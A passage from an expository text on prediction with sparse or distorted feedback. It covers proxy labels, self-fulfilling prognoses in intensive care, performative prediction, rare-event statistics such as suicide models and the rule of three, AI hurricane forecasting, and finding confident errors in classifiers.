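An organisation that can't wait for an outcome, or can't measure it, may train its model on a proxy outcome. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists proxies used in health care, including billing codes, laboratory results, and readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome. A model trained on a proxy learns to predict the proxy, even where it differs from the real outcome.

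The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The extra care was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy, since sick people generally need more treatment. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

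At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had had the same chance of selection.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this, because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing its scores with a second measure, the number of chronic conditions in each patient's records. They also showed that a label combining health with cost would remove most of the bias. Child protection agencies would find such a comparison harder. Allegheny County's tool predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home, and the files contain no second measure that would reveal harm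 nobody reported.

### Expert opinion as ground truth

Many medical models learn from labels that experts assign, such as radiologists' readings of scans. Researchers often call these labels the ground truth, although specialists frequently disagree on them. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) consider unreliable labels perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning.

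Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and that specialists recognise 80 of these but always miss the other 20, which show an early form. One model copies the specialists exactly, and another finds all 100. If researchers treat the specialists' verdicts as the correct answers, the first model gets the higher score even though it misses 20 cases. It scores 100%, while the second scores 98% because its 20 extra discoveries count as false alarms.

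A model trained on experts' verdicts may still be more accurate than the experts. Goldberg's formulas, which imitated clinicians without their inconsistency, were usually more accurate than the clinicians, but he could show this only because he had a separate diagnosis for each patient. Cabitza and colleagues recommend collecting labels from several experts and using post-mortem diagnoses where they exist. A post-mortem might help with the 20 early cases, but extra experts would not, because every specialist misses them.

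### How a prognosis can cause a death

After cardiac arrest, a prediction can affect the outcome, as it did for the physician whose unwashed hands spread typhoid. When doctors predict that a patient won't recover and withdraw life support, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. It also gives the next doctor who sees the same test result one more reason for pessimism.

Many of the deaths from which doctors learn follow a decision to withdraw care. In the hospital records behind *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, nearly all deaths from brain injury occurred after staff had withdrawn care. Staff had also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still uncertain.

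Doctors sometimes withdraw life support before a patient has had much time to wake. Among the patients studied by Elmer and colleagues, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest. Of the patients who woke and survived to leave hospital, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake. The patients who died may have been much sicker, so these figures don't show how many of them would have woken later.

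*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because they predict that a patient will die. If the patient would have died a week later on full treatment, the prediction was right, and the withdrawal changed only the time and manner of death. If the patient would have woken, the prediction was wrong and the withdrawal caused the death. The hospital's records do not show which was the case.

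Of Elmer and colleagues' 2,391 patients, 620 woke and left hospital, 340 had a clearly bad outcome, and the specialists reviewed the deaths of the other 1,431. From these records, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 26% (if none of those 1,431 could have recovered) to 86% (if all of them could have). Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence from outside the records.

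### More deaths and a better score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's discrimination can improve because patients are being harmed, so a hospital that monitors discrimination could miss such harm. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to dying patients. To spare people the side effects, it decides to treat only those expected to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those it helps most. Without it they die even sooner, which improves the model's discrimination.

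The invented figures below show what happens to 100 patients with each type of tumour.

| Policy | Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |

When a model makes only two different predictions, as here, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who were given the better prognosis and the share of deaths among people given the worse one, each taken out of all survivors and all deaths. Under the old policy these shares were 80 of 120 survivors (67%) and 60 of 80 deaths (75%), for an AUC of 0.71. Under the new policy both are 80 of 100, for an AUC of 0.80. The AUC rose because twenty more people died within six months, all of them from the group that the model expected to do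 worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on particular numbers. If a centre switches from treating everyone to treating only the group with the better prognosis, and the treatment never does harm, the AUC can't fall, however accurate the model was before the switch. They also work out what a change in AUC means under other policies.

| Earlier policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
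|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Patients were harmed | Patients benefited |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good prognosis | Patients benefited | Patients were harmed |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Patients benefited | Patients were harmed |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Patients were harmed | Patients benefited |

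The table assumes two groups of patients, an earlier policy that treated both alike, and no change in the mix of patients. Few real hospitals are this simple, but the table still shows that a higher AUC does not always mean a better policy.

Checking calibration would give some warning in the radiotherapy example. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of surviving six months, and only 20% did. But if staff responded by lowering the model's prediction to 20%, the model would be perfectly calibrated again, and withholding radiotherapy would look even more reasonable.

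Good calibration both before and after a hospital starts using a model does not prove that the model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that such a model has not changed anyone's treatment in a way that affected outcomes. The old treatment policy may still have been harmful. If a hospital has always withdrawn life support after a certain test result, a prediction of death for these patients stays perfectly calibrated, even if some of them could have recovered.

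### What experts think would have happened

Specialists' opinions can provide some of the evidence that the records lack. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used specialists' estimates collected by Elmer and colleagues. Their data covered 1,068 cardiac-arrest patients with a usable outcome and 1,429 for whom nobody could know what continued treatment would have achieved. They trained some neural networks only on the known outcomes, and others on the specialists' estimates as well, giving extra weight in the second group to known bad outcomes.

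| Training of the network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists' estimates, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 percentage points |
| Moderate use of specialists' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 percentage points |
| Strong use of specialists' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 percentage points |

The three networks rank patients about equally well but give very different probabilities. The first network learned from the patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom had recovered, and then gave fairly high chances of recovery to patients whom the specialists had considered almost hopeless. A family deciding whether to continue life support would get very different estimates from the first network and the third.

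The third network overcorrected, becoming so pessimistic that it also underestimated the chances of patients who did recover. It scored 0.407, much worse than the roughly 0.22 it would have scored by giving every patient with a known outcome the 68% base rate. Shen and colleagues call this a trade-off that developers should report openly. The trade-off may be partly due to the limited information the networks had, such as age, heart rhythm and early responses. Better information might help a model tell the two groups of patients apart.

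Whether the third network's low probabilities are more accurate for the unknown cases depends on how accurate the specialists' judgements were. Elmer and colleagues tested the specialists by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The specialists could recognise good prospects, since their median estimate for these patients was a better than even chance of recovery and no estimate was below the 25–50% band. They were also consistent, giving nearly the same answers when they saw 34 cases again at least a year later.

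No such test covered their very low estimates, which matter most for withdrawing life support. Specialists reviewing the same patient often disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1%, and specialists from the hospital that had treated the patients were more pessimistic than outsiders. The specialists knew that these patients had died, and they had developed their expertise without seeing what happens when treatment continues in such cases. They may therefore share a mistake, like the specialists who all missed the early disease on the scans. If so, a network that agrees with them to within five percentage points would make the same mistake.

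### Warnings that work and look wrong

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid. Suppose the system flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop dangerously low blood pressure without early treatment, and the treatment prevents it in 45 of those 60. The records then show 15 correct warnings and 85 apparent false alarms, although only 40 were false.

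The system appears less accurate as early treatment prevents more of the drops in blood pressure it predicts. Staff may stop trusting it, or managers may switch it off because its accuracy has fallen since the original tests. Retraining could make matters worse if the new records don't show who received early treatment. The model may learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well, and stop flagging them. Those patients would then miss early treatment, and their blood pressure would start to fall again.

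Suicide prevention has the same difficulty. If a clinic offers intensive support to a patient with a high risk score and the patient is alive a year later, the support may have saved the patient's life, or the patient may never have been in danger.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often staff act on a model's advice. If they nearly always do and the predicted events seldom follow, the warnings may be preventing those events, but a system that wrongly flags healthy patients would produce the same pattern. Comparing outcomes after followed and ignored warnings would not distinguish the two explanations, because staff probably ignore warnings about patients who look well. Randomly deciding which wards get the system would allow a fair comparison.

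Another approach is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment, such as a patient's chance of survival if life support continues. Doctors and families need this estimate, and it doesn't change when the hospital adopts a new policy on withdrawing life support. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. Ordinary records are enough only under the same conditions as for bail: the files must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and some patients of every kind must have stayed on treatment.

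### When models learn from their own effects

Hospitals and agencies often retrain their models on recent data to keep them accurate. If the model influenced those data, retraining can reinforce its mistakes. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance. The hospital would then have no way of finding out whether ECMO might have improved enough to save some of them.

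Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the general problem performative prediction in 2020. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) summarises the theory. Each model θ, once in use, produces its own population of cases and outcomes, D(θ). A lender's model, for example, affects how applicants present themselves and which of them get the money to start a business. Retraining means choosing the model with the smallest average error on D(θ), the data produced under the old model. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error when each is tested on the data it would itself produce.

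Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. This stability shows only that the model fits outcomes its own predictions have influenced, though a developer might take it as a sign that the model is correct.

Suppose 100 comatose patients have identical files, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. The hospital withdraws life support whenever the model gives a chance of recovery below 10%.

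| Model's first prediction | What the hospital does | Patients who recover | Prediction after retraining | Brier score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Withdraws life support | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 20% | Continues treatment | 20 | 20% | 0.16 |

Both retrained models are stable. With the first, every patient dies as predicted, so it is perfectly calibrated and has a perfect Brier score. It is even performatively optimal, because its error is zero, the lowest possible. With the second, 20 more patients live, but it scores worse because it can't predict which ones. The model the hospital ends up with depends on where retraining started. The proof that retraining converges does not cover this case, because a tiny change in the prediction at the 10% cut-off completely changes the outcome.

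The same could happen in child protection. A high score from a model that predicts removal from home may prompt an investigation, and officials are more likely to remove a child whose family they investigate. The removals would then seem to confirm the scores. Retraining could produce a stable model that predicts removals very well, whether or not the children with the highest scores are in the most danger.

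Selective labels make retraining even less reliable. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender who retrains only on approved applicants can end up arbitrarily far from the model that complete data would have produced, even if the model doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. They propose assuming a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then choosing the model that does best when the missing outcomes are as unfavourable as that range allows. In a lending simulation, this gave results close to those of retraining with every outcome known. As with the limits on jailed defendants' risk, the method depends on someone choosing a range that contains the true value.

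For models that assess whether treatment is futile, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers the simpler precaution of giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would keep a model from counting every death after treatment is withdrawn as full confirmation of the prediction. It would also leave the model with less data, mostly from patients whose treatment continued. If doctors continued treatment mainly for patients who already looked likely to recover, the model would still have little data on the patients they considered hopeless.

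## What can be learned about rare events?

Rare events are hard to learn about even with prompt, complete and accurate records, because there are so few of them. It is hard to predict who will have a rare outcome, and also hard to show that a predictor can do so. A field can have one of these problems without the other. Health services have recorded hundreds of thousands of suicides and episodes of self-harm, enough for researchers to measure how well models predict them, and most models predict them poorly. Even if a nuclear warning system were perfect, nobody could show this from its record without real attacks.

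### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a disorder affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches 80% of cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people without the disorder (its specificity). The table shows the results of testing 100,000 people.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disorder | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **10,070** | **89,930** | **100,000** |

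Only 80 of the 10,070 people flagged, or 0.8%, have the disorder. The test is still informative, because a flagged person is about eight times as likely to have the disorder as the average person. This factor comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the test's sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases it flags, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result, so odds of 1 to 999 become 8 to 999.

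For half of the alarms to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999. A test that still caught 80% of cases would then need to correctly rule out 99.92% of non-cases. The AUC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on the ratio of non-cases to cases.

### Machine learning and suicide

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies, which together covered 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Some were cohort studies, which follow a group of people and record who comes to harm. Others were case-control studies, which pick people who came to harm and compare them with people who did not.

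| Outcome and type of study | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Case-control studies tend to exaggerate accuracy and often include as many cases as non-cases. With equal numbers, the likelihood ratio of about 9 in the last row would mean that 90% of alarms were correct. Spittal and colleagues recalculated the share of correct alarms with a realistic base rate of 2.1%, and it fell to 16%.

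The same model would be more useful in groups where the outcome is more common. With a likelihood ratio of 10, only 0.1% of the people it flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year. Among people treated at a hospital for self-harm, 17% of those flagged would die by suicide and 66% would harm themselves again. But clinicians mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is lower. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, for instance, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks.

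Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older questionnaires. In the cohort studies, the algorithms classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died as low risk. Real accuracy may be even lower, since only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. However, treatment may have prevented self-harm or death in some of the patients who appear to be false positives.

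### Does a cheap response change the verdict?

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. Keeping 9,990 healthy people in hospital to protect 80 would be indefensible, but telephoning them might be reasonable. Suppose the disorder in the first example always leads to a crisis, and follow-up calls cost $50 per person and prevent one crisis in ten.

| Who gets the calls | Total cost | Crises prevented | Cost per crisis prevented |
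|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,070 people flagged | about $500,000 | 8 | about $63,000 |
| All 100,000 people | $5 million | 10 | $500,000 |

The test makes the calls eight times as cost-effective, even though 99% of them go to people who don't need them.

Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation that reached a similar result for suicide prevention. If the test's specificity was 95%, contacting patients and following them up could be cost-effective at a sensitivity of at least 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, required a sensitivity of at least 36%. The models in the cohort studies exceed both thresholds. Spittal and colleagues still object that most people who go on to harm themselves would score too low to get help. They would instead give every patient treated for self-harm an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that can be changed, and proven aftercare.

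Their objection is convincing where a service can afford to help everyone, because it doesn't need to predict who will come to harm. It is weaker where places are limited. They cite a study in which the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days, whereas 5% chosen at random would account for about 5%. This can justify using a model to decide who gets extra help if the help is cheap and harmless and nobody loses help because of a low score, but it doesn't justify detaining people with high scores.

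### What a clean record can show

A statistician can set an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. If the risk in each independent trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, and a higher risk would make it even smaller. The "rule of three" therefore takes 3/n as the upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, recommended the rule to surgeons in 1995. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can say only that the risk is probably below 3%.

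There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945. If each year counts as an independent trial with the same risk, the upper limit on that risk is nearly 4% a year. The table shows how little the record helps to distinguish between risks below that limit.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
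| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 0.1% a year thinks a war in the next century is unlikely, while someone who puts it at 1% thinks it is more likely than not. The past 80 years without a nuclear war favour the lower figure by only about two to one. They are even weaker evidence if the risk has changed, as today's weapons, governments and warning systems differ from those of 1960.

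The limit is also a poor estimate of the risk, because it is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that comparisons based on them can be incoherent. For example, a new operation with no deaths in 50 patients has an upper limit of 6%, and an established one with 20 deaths in 1,000 patients has an estimated risk of 2%. A hospital that rejected the new operation on these figures would be comparing a worst case with a best estimate.

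Even a large database may contain few cases that test whether a model misses rare events. Suppose a model screens 100,000 child protection referrals and flags all ten children who later die. Only those ten cases show whether it misses deaths, and the exact version of the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 26% for its miss rate.

### Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk

A decision may depend on whether a risk is 1% or 2%, because a 2% risk means twice as many deaths. In 100 cases, an analyst would expect one event if the risk is 1% and two if it is 2%, but chance could easily produce either number under either risk. In 1,000 cases, the analyst would expect 10 events or 20. An analyst who concludes that the risk is 2% after seeing 15 or more events, and 1% otherwise, will be wrong about 8% of the time if the risk is 1% and about 10% of the time if it is 2%. Telling the two apart with reasonable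 confidence therefore takes roughly 1,000 cases, which for a yearly risk of nuclear war would mean 1,000 years.

The Brier score has this problem too. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who always says 2% scores only 0.0001 worse on average than one who always says 1%, and a few more or fewer events than expected by chance can easily hide that difference.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 houses in one valley and none of them floods this year. The rule of three would put the yearly risk below 0.3%. But if the river floods either all the houses or none, the 1,000 dry houses count as only one observation.

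Most correlations are weaker than this. When cases come in equal groups of m, and the outcomes of two cases in the same group have a correlation of ρ, n cases provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, with 100 patients each and a correlation of 0.1 within each hospital, provide about as much information as 92 independent patients. Political forecasts have the same problem, because a single war can determine the outcomes of hundreds of them.

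### AI and the hurricanes of 2025 and 2026

In weather forecasting, a predictor gets plenty of feedback on ordinary cases and very little on extreme ones. An AI weather model can learn from decades of global data, but those data include few of the strongest hurricanes.

*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center found that Google DeepMind's model beat every other computer model at predicting both the path and the strength of Atlantic storms in 2025. In preliminary figures for 13 storms, its five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics-based model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). Hurricane Isaias came ashore in the western Florida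 Panhandle. KJZZ reports that DeepMind's model had predicted this from the start, while conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana.

The model also did well on Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Melissa's winds reached about 185 mph, making it one of the most intense Atlantic hurricanes on record, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). KSL reports that the model helped the Hurricane Center predict Category 5, the top of the scale, when Melissa's winds were still 80 mph. The center's scientists warn against judging a model by one storm. Even a whole season contains few independent tests, because forecasts for the same hurricane tend to be right or wrong together.

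*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) confirms the advantage on storm paths in a larger comparison of DeepMind's model with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that shows a range of possible outcomes. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the AI ensemble gave a higher probability than the ECMWF ensemble to the storm's actual positions. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

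Hurricane Melissa was rare, but the model had learned from similar storms. Google trained its cyclone model partly on a database of nearly 5,000 storms since 1980, according to Fox Weather's *Google releases AI-based weather model aimed at improving hurricane forecasts*. The successful forecast therefore doesn't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

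In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out all periods with tropical storms of roughly Category 3 or above. They tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, so they also trained a version with a random quarter of the data removed but every strong storm kept.

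The version trained on randomly reduced data forecast Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on all the data. The version trained without strong storms failed, so having less data did not by itself cause the failure. When a test storm approached the greatest strength in that version's training data, the model forecast almost no further strengthening. When a storm started out stronger than that, the model forecast that it would weaken. It predicted that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would be a moderate Category 3.

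Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness, because the version without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm paths. Its forecast for Lee also gave no sign of being wrong. This makes Lee an unknown unknown, a case where a predictor is confident but wrong because it lacks the data that would lower its confidence.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with strong storms removed from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Strong storms from elsewhere helped these versions forecast Category 5 storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. For three of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

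The examples had to come from the same kind of storm. The training data for all versions included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, which is a sign of strength, but these did not help. Tropical storms get their energy from the heat that moist air releases as it condenses, while storms at higher latitudes depend on temperature differences between air masses. Borrowed cases are therefore useful when they have the same causes as the rare event. A hospital that always withdraws life support early might learn from hospitals that continue it, if their patients and treatments are otherwise similar.

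Sun and colleagues tested only one model, because each of its 25 training runs took about a week on four powerful chips. They expect similar models to share the weakness. A later paper, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), withheld the most extreme rainstorms from a different kind of AI, one that generates artificial storms. The model still produced many storms in the missing range. But generating a plausible extreme storm is a different task from forecasting when and where a real one will strike.

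### Why physics can extrapolate

A physics-based model uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move, and these equations hold whether or not the resulting weather has ever occurred. Similarly, someone who knows the laws of motion can work out how far a ball will travel if it is thrown faster than ever before, while someone who has only a table of past throws has to guess how the pattern continues.

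Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this difference in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, which tested forecasts of heat, cold and wind beyond the local records for 1979 to 2017. Most of the AI models were more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on ordinary temperatures, but the physics-based model was more accurate on records. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The study counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, but these amount to far fewer independent cases because one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points on the map.

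Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell favours models that predict too many records. A model that predicted a record every day would never miss one, and its false alarms would not count. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, and the physics-based model also did better in further checks that counted false alarms. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking changed with the scoring method. The table gives the paper's results for heat records in 2022.

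| Model | Records it missed | Its record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% |

The physics-based model looks best if the main concern is missed heatwaves, and Aurora looks best if it is false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models discriminated about equally well and differed mainly in calibration, which is easier to correct than discrimination.

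The AI models were cautious partly because developers had trained them to give the single forecast with the smallest average squared error. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 30°C, that forecast is 33°C, even though the model may have detected the risk of extreme heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing ensembles of forecasts. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for DeepMind's AI ensemble. Three days ahead, the AI ensemble's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble removed most of these misses but improved its Brier score by only 14%.

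These results cover one year and one type of extreme, but they are good evidence that AI models can forecast local records. They are also consistent with the experiment with the missing storms. A temperature that breaks the July record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model can learn about such heat from other places, as FourCastNet learned about Atlantic hurricanes from Pacific ones. When strong storms were missing everywhere, FourCastNet had nothing comparable to learn from.

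Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. Physics-based models also helped produce the weather records used to train the AI models, a Hurricane Center official told The Straits Times. Physics helps in a similar way, to some extent, with nuclear warning. Child protection and suicide prevention have no comparable equations, so a model's prediction for a family or patient unlike any in its records can be based only on those records.

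## Can a system recognise the cases it does not understand?

A model that relies only on its own records would be safer if it warned staff about any family or patient unlike those in the records. Staff could then set the prediction aside and look for other evidence. Without a warning, the risk score for such a case looks like any other.

### Known and unknown unknowns

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) takes two terms for this difference from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. A known unknown is a case that a predictor marks as doubtful, for example by giving each of two diagnoses a chance of about 50%. An unknown unknown is a case that it gets wrong with confidence, as the weather model trained without strong storms did with Hurricane Lee. A doctor can respond to a known unknown by ordering another test, but a confident mistake gives the doctor no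 reason to order one, and where feedback is sparse nobody may ever discover the mistake.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk, where people can work out the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where they can't. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, add that under risk people also know all the options and their consequences. Knight's distinction is about the situation, while Rumsfeld's terms are about how a predictor responds to it. An analyst who has to say whether a new kind of weapon will lead to war faces uncertainty. She has a known unknown if she admits that she has no basis for a figure, but she may have an unknown unknown if she says 2% and plans as though that figure were as reliable as the odds at roulette.

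### How confident errors arise

One cause of confident errors is a category missing from the training data. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates these animals perfectly, so the program may ignore noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence, because every white animal in its training pictures was a cat. Its confidence in "cat" and "dog" must also add up to 100%, so it might call a kangaroo a cat with 95% confidence.

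A program can also rely on a clue that is absent when the program is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was an excellent clue in the photographs. In practice, the program would be needed before a doctor had made that judgement, when there is no ink. More photographs from the same clinics would only have confirmed that ink predicts cancer.

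The paper is mainly about a less obvious cause, underspecification, in which training can produce many models that fit the available data equally well but behave differently on new cases. This can happen when modelling the early weeks of an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Diseases with very different values of β and D can therefore grow at the same rate at first, as in this invented example.

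| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| People infected per day by each infected person (β) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Days infectious (D) | 10 | 2 |
| Early daily growth rate (β − 1/D) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | about 30% | about 5% |

Case counts from the first weeks can't distinguish the two diseases, although disease A would fill about six times as many beds. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

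D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real systems. They trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The copies' accuracy varied little on the standard test but more on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. In another test, 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on people of other backgrounds, and a formula's accuracy in one group barely predicted its accuracy in the other.

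A developer who trains one model and checks it on held-back cases has therefore picked one of many candidates more or less at random, and the usual accuracy figure does not show whether it is a good one. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for the behaviour that matters in use. Some of these tests require outcomes from the new setting, as the eye photographs did, but others do not. For a model that predicts kidney injury, they changed the recorded time of day of patients' data, which reflects hospital routine more than kidney function. A child protection agency could similarly change the weekday on which a report arrived and see whether the risk score moved. A large shift in the score would reveal a fault before the agency learned what happened to the child, but passing the test would rule out only that fault.

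### Paying people to find the errors

Attenberg and his co-authors studied programs that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Random checks of such programs rarely find the serious mistakes. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a program misses 5% of hateful pages, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one that it missed. Reviewers often check the pages on which the program is least confident instead, but this mostly finds known unknowns.

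They instead paid members of the public to find pages that would fool the program. Players earned a token amount for taking part and up to 50 cents for each error, with more for errors the program made more confidently. Trusted reviewers checked the answers. The first version went wrong because players could submit harmless pages that the program had wrongly blocked, which were much easier to find. The designers then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error.

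| Program | Errors among pages in a standard check | Errors among pages players submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

The standard check already favoured doubtful pages, so the players' advantage over random checks was larger than the table shows. A quarter of the errors they found were pages that the program had passed as harmless with 100% confidence. A new model could learn to classify the errors, which means they followed patterns. The players had found whole types of page that the program missed, such as pages expressing hatred of groups its developers had not considered.

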